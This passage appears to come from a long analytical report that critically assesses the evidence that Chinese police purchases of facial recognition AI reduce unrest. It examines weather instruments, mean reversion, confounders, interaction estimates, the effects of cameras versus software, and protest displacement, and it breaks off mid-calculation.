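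The instrument may well be weak. Weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest, so much of the predictor's power comes from the information about unrest elsewhere in China. Beraja and colleagues also report that LASSO found no weather variable, used alone, that predicted AI purchases. They treat this as a placebo test for a direct effect of weather on purchases. The test would catch a strong direct effect but could miss a modest one, because LASSO discards predictors whose contribution does not outweigh the penalty. If the instrument is weak, a modest direct effect is enough to distort the estimate.

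Using unrest elsewhere in the predictor creates a further problem. In a quarter with unrest on many days across China, the predictor rises most in prefectures with a lot of thunder. The quarter fixed effects remove the national wave of unrest and the prefecture fixed effects remove the local climate, but neither removes their interaction. Thunder is common in Guangdong, which borders Hong Kong. If police there bought more equipment during the 2019 Hong Kong protests because they feared unrest would spread, the method could wrongly attribute those purchases to unrest brought on by the weather. Fixed effects for each province in each quarter would remove much of this problem, but the main regressions include quarter effects only at the national level.

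### The case against weather as an instrument

The broader objection is that weather affects almost everything. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction. If some researchers use rain as an instrument for income and others use it for voter turnout, each group has found a causal path that the other assumes does not exist. Mellon argues that this is strong initial evidence against every study that uses weather as an instrument. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, argued from an earlier version, which listed 137 potential violations, that instrumental variables are less clean than researchers had thought.

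A list of possible routes does not show how much any of them matters in a particular study, since weather may influence hundreds of things that have no effect on police purchasing. Mellon therefore also estimated how large the direct routes would have to be to change published results. According to a summary by the political science website PoliSciData, plausible routes were often large enough to overturn those results.

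Researchers usually test the other causal routes that worry them most. One study, described on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, used rain to estimate the effect of economic growth on civil conflict. Its researchers worried that rain might also keep armies apart by making roads impassable, but found that rainfall did not change the extent of usable roads. According to the blog post, this is suggestive but not definitive, because floods in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months and bad weather makes it harder to gather large groups.

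Beraja and colleagues tested whether storms affect AI procurement through local income or government revenue by controlling for both, and the estimate did not change. But their GDP and revenue figures are annual, so they could miss a storm that disrupts a single quarter. Storms may also affect the results in a way these controls do not cover. GDELT's category of demands includes demands for material aid, so residents asking for help after a flood could count as unrest. If the city also replaces damaged cameras or buys an emergency management system from a facial recognition firm, the storm would lead to both recorded unrest and an AI contract, even if no one protested.

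*Rain, rain, go away* is about what weather may influence, while *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) covers a separate problem, which is that neighbouring places have similar weather. If the outcome also follows regional trends, weather and the outcome may move together by chance. In simulations, standard tests detected a nonexistent effect up to 99 percent of the time, and the problem also appeared in a Norwegian study of rain and voter turnout. The Chinese study is open to the same objection. Its 344 prefectures share 260 weather stations, and its standard errors allow for correlation within a prefecture over time but not between neighbours, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

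In the Norwegian case, the study of spurious effects looked at rainfall on days without an election, which cannot have changed how many people voted. Researchers could run a similar test in China by replacing each prefecture's weather with its weather from another year. If the false weather predicted AI purchases about as often as the real weather, the original result would be weak evidence of a causal effect.

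Casini, McCloskey and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct test for time series, which follow a single unit, such as one country, over time. They identify the observations in which the instrument did not change the suspected cause, and check whether the outcome still varied with the instrument. For one Chinese prefecture, these would be the quarters in which unrest would have been the same whatever the weather. If police still bought more after thunder in those quarters, thunder must affect purchases in some way other than through unrest. The Chinese data cover only about 24 quarters for each prefecture, probably too few for this test, so researchers would have to adapt it to data on many places. Casini and colleagues also found that weak instruments are widespread in applied time-series studies.

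The weather estimate adds only modest support to the ordinary regression and its timing. Beraja and colleagues also found the pattern outside China, where autocracies and weak democracies import more Chinese surveillance AI after unrest. Because purchases tend to follow unrest, comparing buyers with non-buyers would give a misleading picture of whether AI reduces protest, even if a summit had caused both the unrest and the purchases.

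### Why protest falls after a purchase anyway

Suppose a city averages 10 protests a quarter, then has 20 in one quarter and buys a facial recognition system. Protest would probably fall in the next quarter even without the system, because some of what caused the extra protests was temporary. Beraja and colleagues estimate that unrest in one quarter has a correlation of 0.30 with unrest in the next. If about 30 percent of a departure from the average carries over, the expected number of protests without the system is

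10 + 0.30 × (20 − 10) = 13

Suppose that 12 protests take place. A comparison with the previous quarter gives a fall of 8, but the system prevented only one protest:

12 − 20 = (12 − 13) + (13 − 20)

−8 = −1 − 7

The number of protests would have fallen by 7 anyway as it returned towards the average, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown a 35 percent fall even if the system had done nothing.

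A control group helps only if its cities had a similar surge in protests. Suppose protests in cities that bought an AI system jumped from 10 to 20 a quarter before the purchase, then fell to 12 in the quarter after. If the control cities had 10 protests in both of the last two quarters, difference-in-differences gives (12 − 20) − (10 − 10) = −8, the same wrong answer as a simple before-and-after comparison. If the control cities also jumped from 10 to 20 but did not buy, their protests should fall to about 13, and the estimate is (12 − 20) − (13 − 20) = −1. This works only if unrest fades equally fast in both groups, which might not hold if police decided not to buy because they knew their surge was temporary.

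A longer period reduces the problem but can also reverse it. Suppose the system has no effect on protests, and the city had 10, 10, 10 and 20 protests in the four quarters before buying it. If 30 percent of each quarter's departure from 10 carries over to the next, the four quarters after the purchase would have about 13, 10.9, 10.3 and 10.1.

| Comparison | Average before | Average after | Apparent effect of a useless system |
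|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter before and one after | 20 | 13 | −7 |
| Four quarters before and four after | 12.5 | 11.1 | −1.4 |
| The same, without the quarter of the surge | 10 | 11.1 | +1.1 |

Excluding the surge as an unusual quarter makes the useless system appear to cause protest, because some of the unrest is still fading after the purchase.

The estimated effect also depends on how much unrest carries over. If the share were 0.20 instead of 0.30, the expected number of protests in the original example would be 12, and the system would appear to have had no effect. At 0.10, the expected number would be 11, and the system would appear to have caused a protest. Part of the 0.30 may reflect lasting differences between restless and quiet prefectures, in which case the share that carries over within one city is lower. A researcher would need to estimate that share from surges in similar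 cities that did not buy the system.

Comparing purchases and unrest in the same quarter produces the opposite error. Suppose again that AI has no effect on unrest. One standard deviation more unrest in one quarter goes with 0.20 standard deviations more purchases and 0.30 standard deviations more unrest in the next. If nothing else connects them, purchases and unrest in the later quarter will have a correlation of about 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. A regression of unrest on purchases would then wrongly suggest that AI slightly increases unrest.

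### Other confounders and the direction of their bias

Reverse causation is only one reason buyers differ from non-buyers. The table lists other changes that could accompany AI purchases in China, and the error each would probably cause in a study of whether AI reduces recorded protest.

| Confounder | Possible connection with purchases and protest | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Officials who buy AI also stop local media from reporting protests | Exaggerates the reduction |
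| Police hiring | Police recruit more officers after the same unrest that leads them to buy AI | Exaggerates the reduction |
| Grid management | Cities that buy AI also employ more neighbourhood workers to watch residents | Exaggerates the reduction |
| Stability campaigns | Beijing orders restless places to detain activists and upgrade their equipment | Exaggerates the reduction |
| Officials' careers | Ambitious leaders buy AI and also settle or hide disputes before promotion | Exaggerates the reduction |
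| Local growth | Growing cities can afford AI, and growth may calm or provoke residents | Either direction |
| Pandemic controls in 2020 | Places with a lot of AI may also have had the strictest limits on gatherings | Exaggerates the reduction |

Most of these errors make AI look more effective than it is, because governments worried about protest tend to use several methods at once. Some could make it look less effective. For example, a city that cannot find enough grid workers may buy software to replace them, and a study would then understate the software's effect.

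Police hiring is difficult to control for because it can be both a confounder and a result of the purchase. If police recruit more officers because of the unrest, a researcher should control for the extra officers. But if the software caused the fall in hiring that followed AI purchases, that fall is part of the effect of the purchase, and controlling for it would leave that part out of the estimate. Timing helps somewhat, since recruitment that officials approved before the contract cannot be a response to it.

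To test the career explanation, Beraja and colleagues estimated each city leader's chance of promotion from age, time in office and rank. The effect of weather that favours unrest was not noticeably different under leaders with better prospects. This makes ambition a less likely explanation, though two leaders with the same prospects may still differ in how much they will do to hide a protest.

Economic growth can reduce or increase protest. New jobs may reduce grievances, while new housing and factories may lead to the land seizures and evictions that often provoke rural riots. GDP figures don't show whether a city is growing through exports or through demolition and construction. A researcher could add records of land sales to identify where land disputes were most likely.

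Stability campaigns and pandemic lockdowns, like the crackdown under Xi Jinping, are confounders only if they were stricter in places with more AI, which are often large cities. The pandemic would then be a particular problem because the stock of AI only grows, so it was highest in 2020, when restrictions on movement reduced protest.

The pandemic may have little influence on the main Chinese estimates. The unrest data run to 2020, but the sample's 8,167 prefecture-quarters amount to about 24 quarters for each of the 344 prefectures, or six years instead of seven. Most of 2020 therefore appears to be missing from the analysis. Researchers who extend the data past 2019 should report their results with and without the pandemic years.

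## The weather-shock estimate of how facial recognition affects unrest

Chinese police tend to buy facial recognition after unrest, so comparing unrest before and after purchases would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore ask whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it where police have already bought a lot of AI.

The estimate relies on the finding that some weather makes unrest more likely. A prefecture's weather does not depend on what its police have bought. The stock of AI includes only contracts signed by the end of the previous quarter, so police cannot have bought it in response to unrest caused by the current quarter's weather. If AI helps police identify, stop or deter participants, the same weather should lead to fewer events where the stock is larger.

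The argument also requires that nothing else associated with a large stock of AI weakens the weather's effect on unrest. This premise is the hardest to defend.

Suppose favourable weather has the following effect on the number of unrest events in two prefectures:

| | Unfavourable weather | Favourable weather | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little police AI | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| A lot of police AI | 9 | 16.5 | 7.5 |

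The prefecture with more AI has more unrest in both kinds of weather, as one would expect if police buy AI where unrest is common. The design compares only how much unrest rises in favourable weather. That rise is 10 events in the prefecture with less AI and 7.5 in the one with more, so AI appears to cut the effect of the weather by a quarter.

The comparison does not show whether AI also prevents events unrelated to the weather. Without AI, the second prefecture might have had 9 events in unfavourable weather, or 12. This limits what the study can establish about total unrest.

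### The equation

Beraja and colleagues estimate the following regression:

Unrestᵢₜ = β₁Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Wᵢₜ + β₃(Wᵢₜ × Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αᵢ + ξₜ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the stock of police AI in prefecture i at the end of the previous quarter. Wᵢₜ is "conducive weather", the number of unrest events that the LASSO model from the previous section predicts for quarter t. The other terms are the same as in the regression for purchases. Unrest, weather and the stock are measured in standard deviations from their averages.

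The coefficient β₂ is the effect of one standard deviation more favourable weather in a prefecture with an average stock of AI. β₁ is the effect of one standard deviation more AI when the weather is average. β₃ is the change in the weather's effect for each extra standard deviation of AI. Rearranging the equation gives

effect of the weather = β₂ + β₃S

effect of AI = β₁ + β₃W

If AI suppresses unrest that the weather would otherwise have brought about, β₃ should be negative.

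### The main estimates

The table gives the estimates from two versions of the regression, with standard errors in brackets. The first controls for GDP, and the second also controls for population and government revenue.

| | Controlling for GDP | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable weather (β₂) | 0.918 (0.161) | 0.951 (0.154) |
| Stock of police AI (β₁) | −0.008 (0.004) | −0.002 (0.005) |
| Weather × police AI (β₃) | −0.227 (0.115) | −0.266 (0.125) |

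In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation more favourable weather raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation larger, the increase is 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691 standard deviations. The article's main result on suppression is that one standard deviation more police AI reduces the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, or by 28 percent with all controls.

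The evidence for this result is not strong. The first estimate of β₃ is 1.96 standard errors from zero and just misses significance at the 5 percent level, while the second just reaches it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.45 to 0, so the data are compatible with AI either halving the effect of the weather or not changing it.

The standard errors are probably also too small, because they don't account for the correlation between neighbouring prefectures. Beraja and colleagues report four versions of the regression with different controls, and none would be significant at the 5 percent level if the standard errors were a tenth larger.

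One standard deviation of AI is also hard to interpret. The article's summary table gives the standard deviation of purchases in one quarter, about 3.5 contracts, but not that of the accumulated stock. If each prefecture's purchases varied independently from quarter to quarter, the standard deviation of the stock after 24 quarters would be roughly 3.5 × √24, or 17 contracts. If the same prefectures were always the heaviest buyers, it would be closer to 3.5 × 24, or 84. The estimate therefore probably concerns the effect of a police force having signed dozens more contracts than another. It is weak evidence about what happens when a police force buys its first system.

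The article's graph compares prefectures two standard deviations above and below the average stock of contracts. The equation gives a weather effect of 0.918 − 2 × 0.227 = 0.464 for the high-stock prefectures and 0.918 + 2 × 0.227 = 1.372 for the low-stock ones, a threefold difference. But a stock of contracts cannot be negative, and purchases are very uneven, so probably no prefecture has a stock low enough to match the graph's upper line. If so, the gap between a prefecture with no AI and one with a great deal of it is smaller than the graph implies.

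### What the result implies for total unrest

Reducing the effect of favourable weather on unrest by a quarter does not reduce total unrest by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues do not convert their estimate into a change in total unrest, but their summary statistics allow a rough conversion. Unrest averages 2.419 events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.49.

When the weather is average, W is 0 and β₁ alone gives the effect of police AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI then changes unrest by −0.008 × 18.49, or about −0.15 events a quarter. This is 6 percent of the average, or about one fewer event every seven quarters. With all controls, β₁ is −0.002, which gives a fall of 0.04 events a quarter, or 1.5 percent. This estimate is not statistically different from zero.

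The same figure is also the regression's estimate for all quarters taken together. The effect of AI is β₁ + β₃W, and the average of W is 0, so the average effect is β₁. The falls in favourable weather disappear from the average because the equation also predicts that AI increases unrest when the weather is unfavourable:

| Weather | Effect of one standard deviation more police AI | In events per quarter |
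|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | −0.008 − 0.227 = −0.235 | −4.3 |
| Average | −0.008 | −0.15 |
| One standard deviation below average | −0.008 + 0.227 = +0.219 | +4.0 |

Beraja and colleagues caution that the increase in the last row is not statistically significant and that a model with a linear interaction must predict one. There is little reason to believe that facial recognition causes unrest in bad weather. The linear equation also has a more basic problem, because it implies that weather one standard deviation less favourable would lower unrest by about 17 events in the average prefecture, which has only 2.4.

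The estimated fall is larger if all 2.4 events per quarter in an average prefecture were of the kind that favourable weather brings about, and AI prevented 25 percent of them. Unrest would then fall by 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6 events per quarter. This assumption is generous, since weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest. Depending on the assumption, the same regression is compatible with a fall in total unrest of anywhere from almost nothing to about 25 percent.

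β₁ is also not a reliable estimate of a causal effect, because the weather provides random variation only for the interaction. Reverse causation could make β₁ too high and hide a real reduction in unrest, while censorship could make it too low. Even if the interaction estimate is correct, the total effect is still unknown.

### Police AI combined with cameras

Beraja and colleagues also test whether AI works better together with surveillance cameras. They replace each prefecture's stock of AI in the regression with the product of its AI and camera stocks. The coefficient on the interaction between this product and the weather is −0.569, with a standard error of 0.228, and the coefficient on the weather is 0.911. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock therefore reduces the effect of the weather by 62 percent, which Beraja and colleagues describe as cutting it in half.

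Cameras alone show no such effect. In Beraja and colleagues' appendix, the interaction between the weather and the stock of cameras is +0.057, with a standard error of 0.079. If cameras without software deterred protest, this estimate should have been negative. It differs from the estimate for AI by about two standard errors, assuming the two are independent. The next section covers later studies that measure cameras in different ways.

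The result for the combined stock is harder to interpret than its size suggests. Its direct coefficient, the equivalent of β₁, is +0.246 and statistically significant. In average weather, one standard deviation more of the combined stock goes with 0.246 × 18.49, or about 4.5 more events a quarter, nearly three times the usual number in total. The net effect is

0.246 − 0.569W

which is negative only when W is above 0.43. Weather that favourable would add about 0.43 × 0.911 × 18.49, or 7 events, to an average prefecture that normally has 2.4, so it must be rare. In most quarters, the equation therefore associates AI and cameras with more unrest. The article's reassurance about the linear model does not help here, because it concerns an increase that was not statistically significant.

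Reverse causation is the most likely reason for the positive coefficient (+0.246). Beraja and colleagues find that one standard deviation more unrest is followed by 0.68 standard deviations more joint purchases of AI and cameras, a much stronger response than for AI alone, so prefectures with a large combined stock are the ones with persistent unrest. But selection strong enough to produce that coefficient may also have affected the interaction.

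The comparison of 62 percent with 25 percent does not establish that cameras make AI more effective, either. The regression includes only the product of the two stocks, not each stock separately. Most prefectures with a large product also have a large stock of AI, so the product may partly measure AI alone. A few big buyers will also dominate the product more than they dominate either stock, so one standard deviation of the product probably represents a larger difference between places than one standard deviation of either stock. A clearer test would include AI, cameras and their product in one regression, each interacted with the weather.

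### Protests, demands and threats

The appendix repeats the regression separately for protests, demands and threats. Each category is in units of its own standard deviation. Multiplying each interaction by that standard deviation gives the number of events that one standard deviation more police AI prevents in a quarter with favourable weather (W = 1), compared with average weather:

| Category | Effect of the weather | Weather × police AI | Cut in the weather's effect | Events prevented |
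|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 0.515 | −0.176 (0.090) | 34% | 0.8 |
| Demands | 1.063 | −0.055 (0.157) | 5% | 0.3 |
| Threats | 0.979 | −0.327 (0.216) | 33% | 3.1 |
| All unrest | 0.918 | −0.227 (0.115) | 25% | 4.2 |

About three quarters of the estimated reduction in unrest is in threats, and only a fifth is in protests. The estimate for threats is imprecise, about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The estimated proportional reduction is larger for protests than for all unrest, and with all controls the estimate for protests is −0.149 (standard error 0.065), which is significant at the 5 percent level. This is some evidence that AI reduces protest itself, but the number of protests involved is small. At average weather, one standard deviation more AI goes with 0.03 fewer protests a quarter, or one fewer every eight years, and this estimate is not statistically significant.

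The estimated reduction is about the same for threats as for protests. This counts against selective censorship as the explanation, because censorship should produce a smaller reduction for threats, the least sensitive category. But the estimates are too uncertain to rule censorship out, and the estimated reduction for demands is close to zero, which neither censorship nor effective AI readily explains.

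### Testing the checks

Prefectures that buy a lot of police AI may differ from others in ways that also affect how unrest responds to the weather. Beraja and colleagues test several such differences.

#### AI bought by other agencies

A local government that buys a lot of AI may also be modern and well run, which might keep unrest low whatever the weather. If so, AI bought by schools, hospitals and state banks should appear to reduce unrest too. The interaction between the weather and this non-police AI is −0.044 (standard error 0.030), which is not statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to police AI.

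This is a useful placebo test, but a significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other do not prove that the two differ. The estimates differ by 0.227 − 0.044 = 0.183. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.115² + 0.030²) = 0.119

so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, too small to be significant at the 5 percent level. The estimates come from the same prefectures and may well be correlated, so the correct test would include both stocks in one regression and compare their interactions directly.

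The placebo works better for protests alone, where the interaction is −0.004 for other agencies' AI and −0.176 for police AI, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors. For demands, the two interactions are almost the same, at −0.045 and −0.055.

The test also depends on correctly separating police contracts from other contracts, and the published counts give reason to doubt that separation. Even if it were perfect, the test would detect only differences between prefectures that lead all agencies to buy AI. Leaders preoccupied with control may buy police software, recruit informers and press editors to drop stories, but they have no reason to buy more AI for hospitals, so the test would miss this difference.

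#### Past unrest

Because police buy AI after unrest, a larger stock of AI might just indicate that a place has had unrest, which could have made people there more cautious or the police more alert. To test this, Beraja and colleagues replace the stock of AI with unrest in the previous quarter. Its interaction with the weather is −0.011, with a standard error of 0.019, so recent unrest does not noticeably change the effect of the weather.

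But one quarter of unrest captures little of a prefecture's history. Its stock of AI reflects purchases over as much as six years, and a crackdown after a major protest could discourage people for just as long. A better test would use total unrest over the same years as the contracts. It would also keep the AI terms in the regression to see whether their estimate shrinks when past unrest has its own interaction.

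#### Police hiring

Beraja and colleagues check the role of police hiring by adding past police recruitment and its interaction with the weather to the version with all controls, while keeping the AI terms. The estimate for the interaction between AI and the weather hardly changes, from −0.266 to −0.272. Recruitment is therefore unlikely to explain the result, at least as far as official hiring records measure it. Those records do not cover informers or neighbourhood grid workers.

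#### Officials' careers

Ambitious officials might buy AI and also suppress unrest by other means. To test this, Beraja and colleagues interact the weather with each city leader's estimated chance of promotion. The interaction coefficient is −0.015, with a standard error of 0.016, so ambition seems to make little difference.

The appendix describes this regression as using the same specification as the main one, yet the effect of the weather is 0.571 instead of 0.918, and its standard error is a tenth as large. The sample, the weather measure or the method of calculating standard errors probably differs, which makes the check hard to compare with the main result. Like the check for past unrest, this regression leaves out the stock of AI, so it does not show whether the estimate for AI would hold if ambition had its own interaction.

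### The stock of AI grows over time

All these checks concern differences between prefectures, but change over time is a more serious problem. The stock of AI rises as contracts accumulate, and Beraja and colleagues report that purchases have increased steadily since 2013. Anything else that gradually weakened the link between the weather and recorded unrest would therefore look like an effect of AI.

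Suppose that facial recognition does nothing, but that censorship becomes stricter across the country between 2014 and 2019. Favourable weather then adds 10 recorded events in every prefecture in 2014 and only 6 in 2019:

| | Stock of AI in 2014 | Effect of the weather in 2014 | Stock of AI in 2019 | Effect of the weather in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light buyer | 1 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Heavy buyer | 5 | 10 | 55 | 6 |

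A straight line through these four points falls by 0.064 events per contract. The 44 extra contracts that one prefecture has in 2019 would therefore seem to prevent almost three events, even though the weather has the same effect in both prefectures.

The quarter fixed effects do not solve this problem, because they remove changes in average unrest from quarter to quarter but not changes in how strongly unrest responds to the weather. The controls for GDP, population and revenue have the same limitation. They allow the amount of unrest in any quarter to differ between richer and poorer prefectures, but not the effect of weather on unrest.

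A researcher could address this by letting the effect of the weather differ in every quarter. The estimate would then depend only on comparing prefectures with different stocks of AI in the same quarter, and in the example it would correctly be zero. Letting the effect also differ between prefectures would account for lasting differences, such as a large population of factory workers or an unusually strict police force. With only about 24 quarters for each prefecture, though, this version might leave too little variation for a precise estimate.

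The weather measure makes the problem worse because it depends partly on whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. A prefecture with a large stock of AI may therefore appear less affected by bad weather when it is really less affected by national waves of unrest. AI could be the reason, but so could local censorship or police who mobilise quickly when trouble starts in other cities.

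Local censorship could produce the whole estimate even if it did not change over time. Suppose the weather caused 10 extra events in every prefecture, and newspapers reported all 10 in prefectures with little AI but only 7.5 in those with a lot. AI would then appear to reduce weather-driven unrest by a quarter. The similar estimated reductions for protests and threats are only limited evidence against this explanation.

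AI in one prefecture might also lead organisers to hold events in the next, which would make AI seem to prevent unrest that it only displaced. Suppose that the weather would bring 10 events to each prefecture, and that 2 move from the first to the second. The counts become 8 and 12, a difference of 4, although the total is still 20. Displacement is probably a minor problem for disputes tied to a particular factory or piece of land, and a greater one for people who travel to a large city to petition officials.

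If big cities buy the most AI and have the most unrest, favourable weather should add more events there than in small prefectures, because more people can take part. That would push the interaction towards a positive number, which makes the negative one that Beraja and colleagues found more convincing. A model of percentage changes would deal with differences in size more directly and would not predict negative numbers of events.

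### Replications and reanalyses

The data and code have been public since May 2023 (*Replication Data for: "AI-tocracy"*, Yuchtman, Beraja and colleagues, 2023), and other researchers could use them to run most of the tests suggested above. Nobody appears to have published a comment on the estimate or a reanalysis of it.

Reanalyses of similar work give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), independent teams reanalyzed 110 articles published in leading journals in 2022 and 2023. They reproduced the published results from the original data and code in about 85 percent of cases. When they made different but reasonable choices in the analysis, 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their sign. The share was only 45 percent when they changed how they measured the outcome,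 for instance by using logarithms or sorting it into categories.

The estimate for police AI is probably more fragile than the typical result in that project, because it is so close to the significance threshold that small changes could move it to either side. The choice of outcome measure also matters, since a few prefectures with very many events account for most of the variation. Losing significance would not mean the effect is zero. In the same project, the median estimate after reanalysis was 99 percent of the original size, so changes in the analysis more often added uncertainty than made effects disappear.

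### How far the claim extends

MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* reports that the Chinese government has successfully limited protest with facial recognition, and quotes Martin Beraja, one of the researchers, as saying that the technology appears "effective in chilling unrest". It also notes that the researchers could not estimate the effect directly. The evidence supports the more limited conclusion that recorded unrest probably responds less to weather that favours protest where police have bought more AI. It is less certain that the AI is the reason, and the study does not measure how much unrest the AI prevents overall.

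Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI accounts for "a component of China's coercive capacity", not that China's political stability depends mainly on it.

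## Cameras, software and officials: which part has the effect

Even if something does reduce unrest in the most heavily equipped Chinese prefectures, it may not be facial recognition. Police there probably also have more cameras, larger databases and more people to follow up alerts. AI surveillance is a compound treatment, meaning several things that tend to arrive together, and an estimate of its effect may reflect any one of them or the combination.

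### What arrives together

According to ChinaFile, officials in Xiqiao, a small district of a fairly ordinary Chinese city, made at least six purchases of surveillance equipment between 2006 and 2019. They wanted at least 1,400 cameras, 300 of them with facial recognition. If protest in Xiqiao fell after 2019, a researcher could not tell whether the software caused the drop or the cameras that officials had been adding since 2006.

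A single purchase can also combine cameras and software. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes a procurement notice for a camera that could track pedestrians and vehicles at once and link faces with bodies, number plates and vehicles. Xu's study also involves combined systems. The street cameras came after the population databases, so the extra detentions may be the result of both together.

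Suppose the number of protests a year in a city depends on its equipment as follows:

| | No recognition software | Recognition software |
|---|---|---|
| No street cameras | 20 | 18 |
| Street cameras | 20 | 14 |

Software without street cameras prevents two protests, perhaps because officers use it on photographs they take themselves. Cameras without software prevent none, and the two together prevent six. If every city had both or neither, researchers would see only the 20 protests with neither and the 14 with both, and could not tell how to divide the six prevented protests between cameras and software.

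Even complete data would not give a single answer. In a city that already has cameras, adding software prevents six protests, so the software seems to do all the work. In a city that already has software, adding cameras prevents four, so the cameras seem to do most of it. Let C be 1 if a city has cameras and F be 1 if it has facial recognition. Then

protests = β₀ + β₁C + β₂F + β₃(C × F)

In the example, β₀ = 20, β₁ = 0, β₂ = −2 and β₃ = −4. The software's effect is β₂ + β₃C, which is −2 without cameras and −6 with them. Because β₃ is negative, cameras and software are complements, meaning that each prevents more protest when the other is present. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much a part adds to the effect of the equipment a city already has than what share of the total effect it accounts for.

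Officials who act on alerts are a third part, which raises the number of possible combinations from four to eight. Researchers will never observe some of these, since probably no police force runs facial recognition without anyone to act on the alerts.

### Cameras and software in the street-view study

The most direct attempt to separate the effects of cameras from those of software is *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in August 2026. The researchers argue that earlier studies disagree because they treat digital surveillance as a single thing. They used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations in China. They linked these cameras to 136,330 protests with known locations and to data on which cities had bought facial recognition.

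Facial recognition capacity was strongly associated with fewer protests in a city, and the association was strongest where cameras were densest. In the equation above, β₂ + β₃C becomes more negative as C rises. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests, so β₁ could be zero. Similarly, Beraja and colleagues estimated a larger effect for AI and cameras combined than for AI alone, and found no clear effect of cameras by themselves.

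The paper's public abstract gives no effect sizes and does not explain how the researchers dealt with reverse causation, in which protest leads cities to adopt facial recognition. That bias alone should make facial recognition appear alongside more protest rather than less. But if the researchers compared cities with their own recent past, some of the apparent reduction could be unrest returning to normal after a surge.

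Cities with the densest cameras are probably richer and have larger, better-organised police forces, which weakens the evidence that cameras and software are complements. Software would seem to work best in those cities even if the cameras contributed nothing, because the police there would act on a match more quickly.

If the photographs show each place at only one moment, a camera that police installed after a protest counts as if it had been there all along. Police have reason to put cameras where people have protested before, so heavily watched places would look prone to protest, which could hide a deterrent effect. The large number of images does not improve the estimate for software, because purchases of facial recognition vary only from city to city, and China has only a few hundred cities.

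### A protest that moves one street away

The street-view researchers also looked within cities. Cameras were associated with fewer protests in the most intensely monitored places, but only within 200 metres. Between 200 and 400 metres there were signs of a small increase, possibly because some protests had moved there, and beyond 400 metres there was no effect.

The earlier examples assume that each place has one outcome with the deployment and one without. This assumption fails when a protest moves from one place to another. When a deployment in one place changes the outcome in another, statisticians call it interference. Suppose streets A and B each have 10 protests a year, and police install cameras on A. One group that would have gathered on A gathers on B instead.

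| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street A (cameras) | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Street B (no cameras) | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Both streets | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose streets A and B each have 10 protests, and installing cameras on A causes one of its protests to move to B. The total is still 20, so the cameras have prevented nothing. A researcher who looks only at A will count one protest as prevented. A researcher who uses B as the control will count two, because difference-in-differences gives (9 − 10) − (11 − 10) = −2. B never had cameras, but its 11 protests do not show what would have happened without them, because they include the one that moved from A.

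One remedy is to use a larger unit, such as the city, so that A and B are in the same total and protest that moves between them cancels out. In the street-view study, protest fell near cameras but there was no reliable change for the whole city, which is what displacement within cities would produce.

Dilution would produce the same pattern. If 5 percent of a city's protests take place in its most heavily watched spots and cameras prevent half of those, the city's total falls by only 2.5 percent, which researchers would probably fail to detect. Finding no city-level effect therefore does not show that the protests moved.

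Distance bands can help to tell the two apart, but displacement is harder to see than the original fall. The ring from 200 to 400 metres around a camera has three times the area of the circle inside it. If protests are spread evenly, a circle with 10 protests has a surrounding ring with 30. Now suppose that 6 protests move from the circle to the ring:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
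| Within 200 metres | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| 200 to 400 metres | 30 | 36 | +20% |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Random variation in a count like this is roughly its square root, or about 3 for the circle and 5.5 for the ring. The loss of six protests in the circle is therefore about twice the normal variation, while the gain of six in the ring is about equal to it. Even if every protest had moved, the data could show a clear fall near the cameras and only suggestive evidence of displacement. To estimate the net effect, researchers would add the changes in both bands and compare the sum with the change farther away.

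Interference can also occur between cities, as when petitioners avoid the provincial capital and protest at home instead, and a city-level study does not remove it. Interference can also make the estimated effect too small. Suppose facial recognition cuts protests in one city from 20 to 14, partly by catching an organiser who also worked in the next city, where protests fall from 20 to 18. Using the second city as the control gives an estimated effect of (14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −4 protests, although the system prevented six in the first city and eight in total.

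### Tracking the people who respond

Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, has studied how Chinese cities make sure that neighbourhood workers act on what the equipment detects, according to the Population Studies and Training Center. These grid workers monitor households and mediate conflicts, but many lack the motivation for risky interventions or the capacity for tedious ones. Their superiors have traditionally had little idea whether they patrol or report honestly, which economists call a principal–agent problem.

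Zhang argues that Chinese cities have reduced this problem by putting the workers under surveillance too. Grid workers must carry smartphones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Zhang calls this surveillance of both citizens and the state's own workers a "two-layer panopticon", after the eighteenth-century design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

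His team collected 51,611 government procurement contracts covering both layers. Cities that adopted digital monitoring of grid workers had a statistically significant fall in protests, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the centre's summary doesn't give the size of the fall or the comparison behind it, so we can't tell from it whether the effect is large or whether the tracking caused it. A city that buys tracking tools may also be hiring more grid workers or carrying out orders from Beijing to prevent unrest.

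According to the summary, each layer can reduce protest on its own, and the two may also reinforce each other. A simple calculation suggests that they should. Suppose that people plan 100 protests. Surveillance detects half of them, workers act on 40 percent of the alerts, and half of their interventions succeed. The number prevented is

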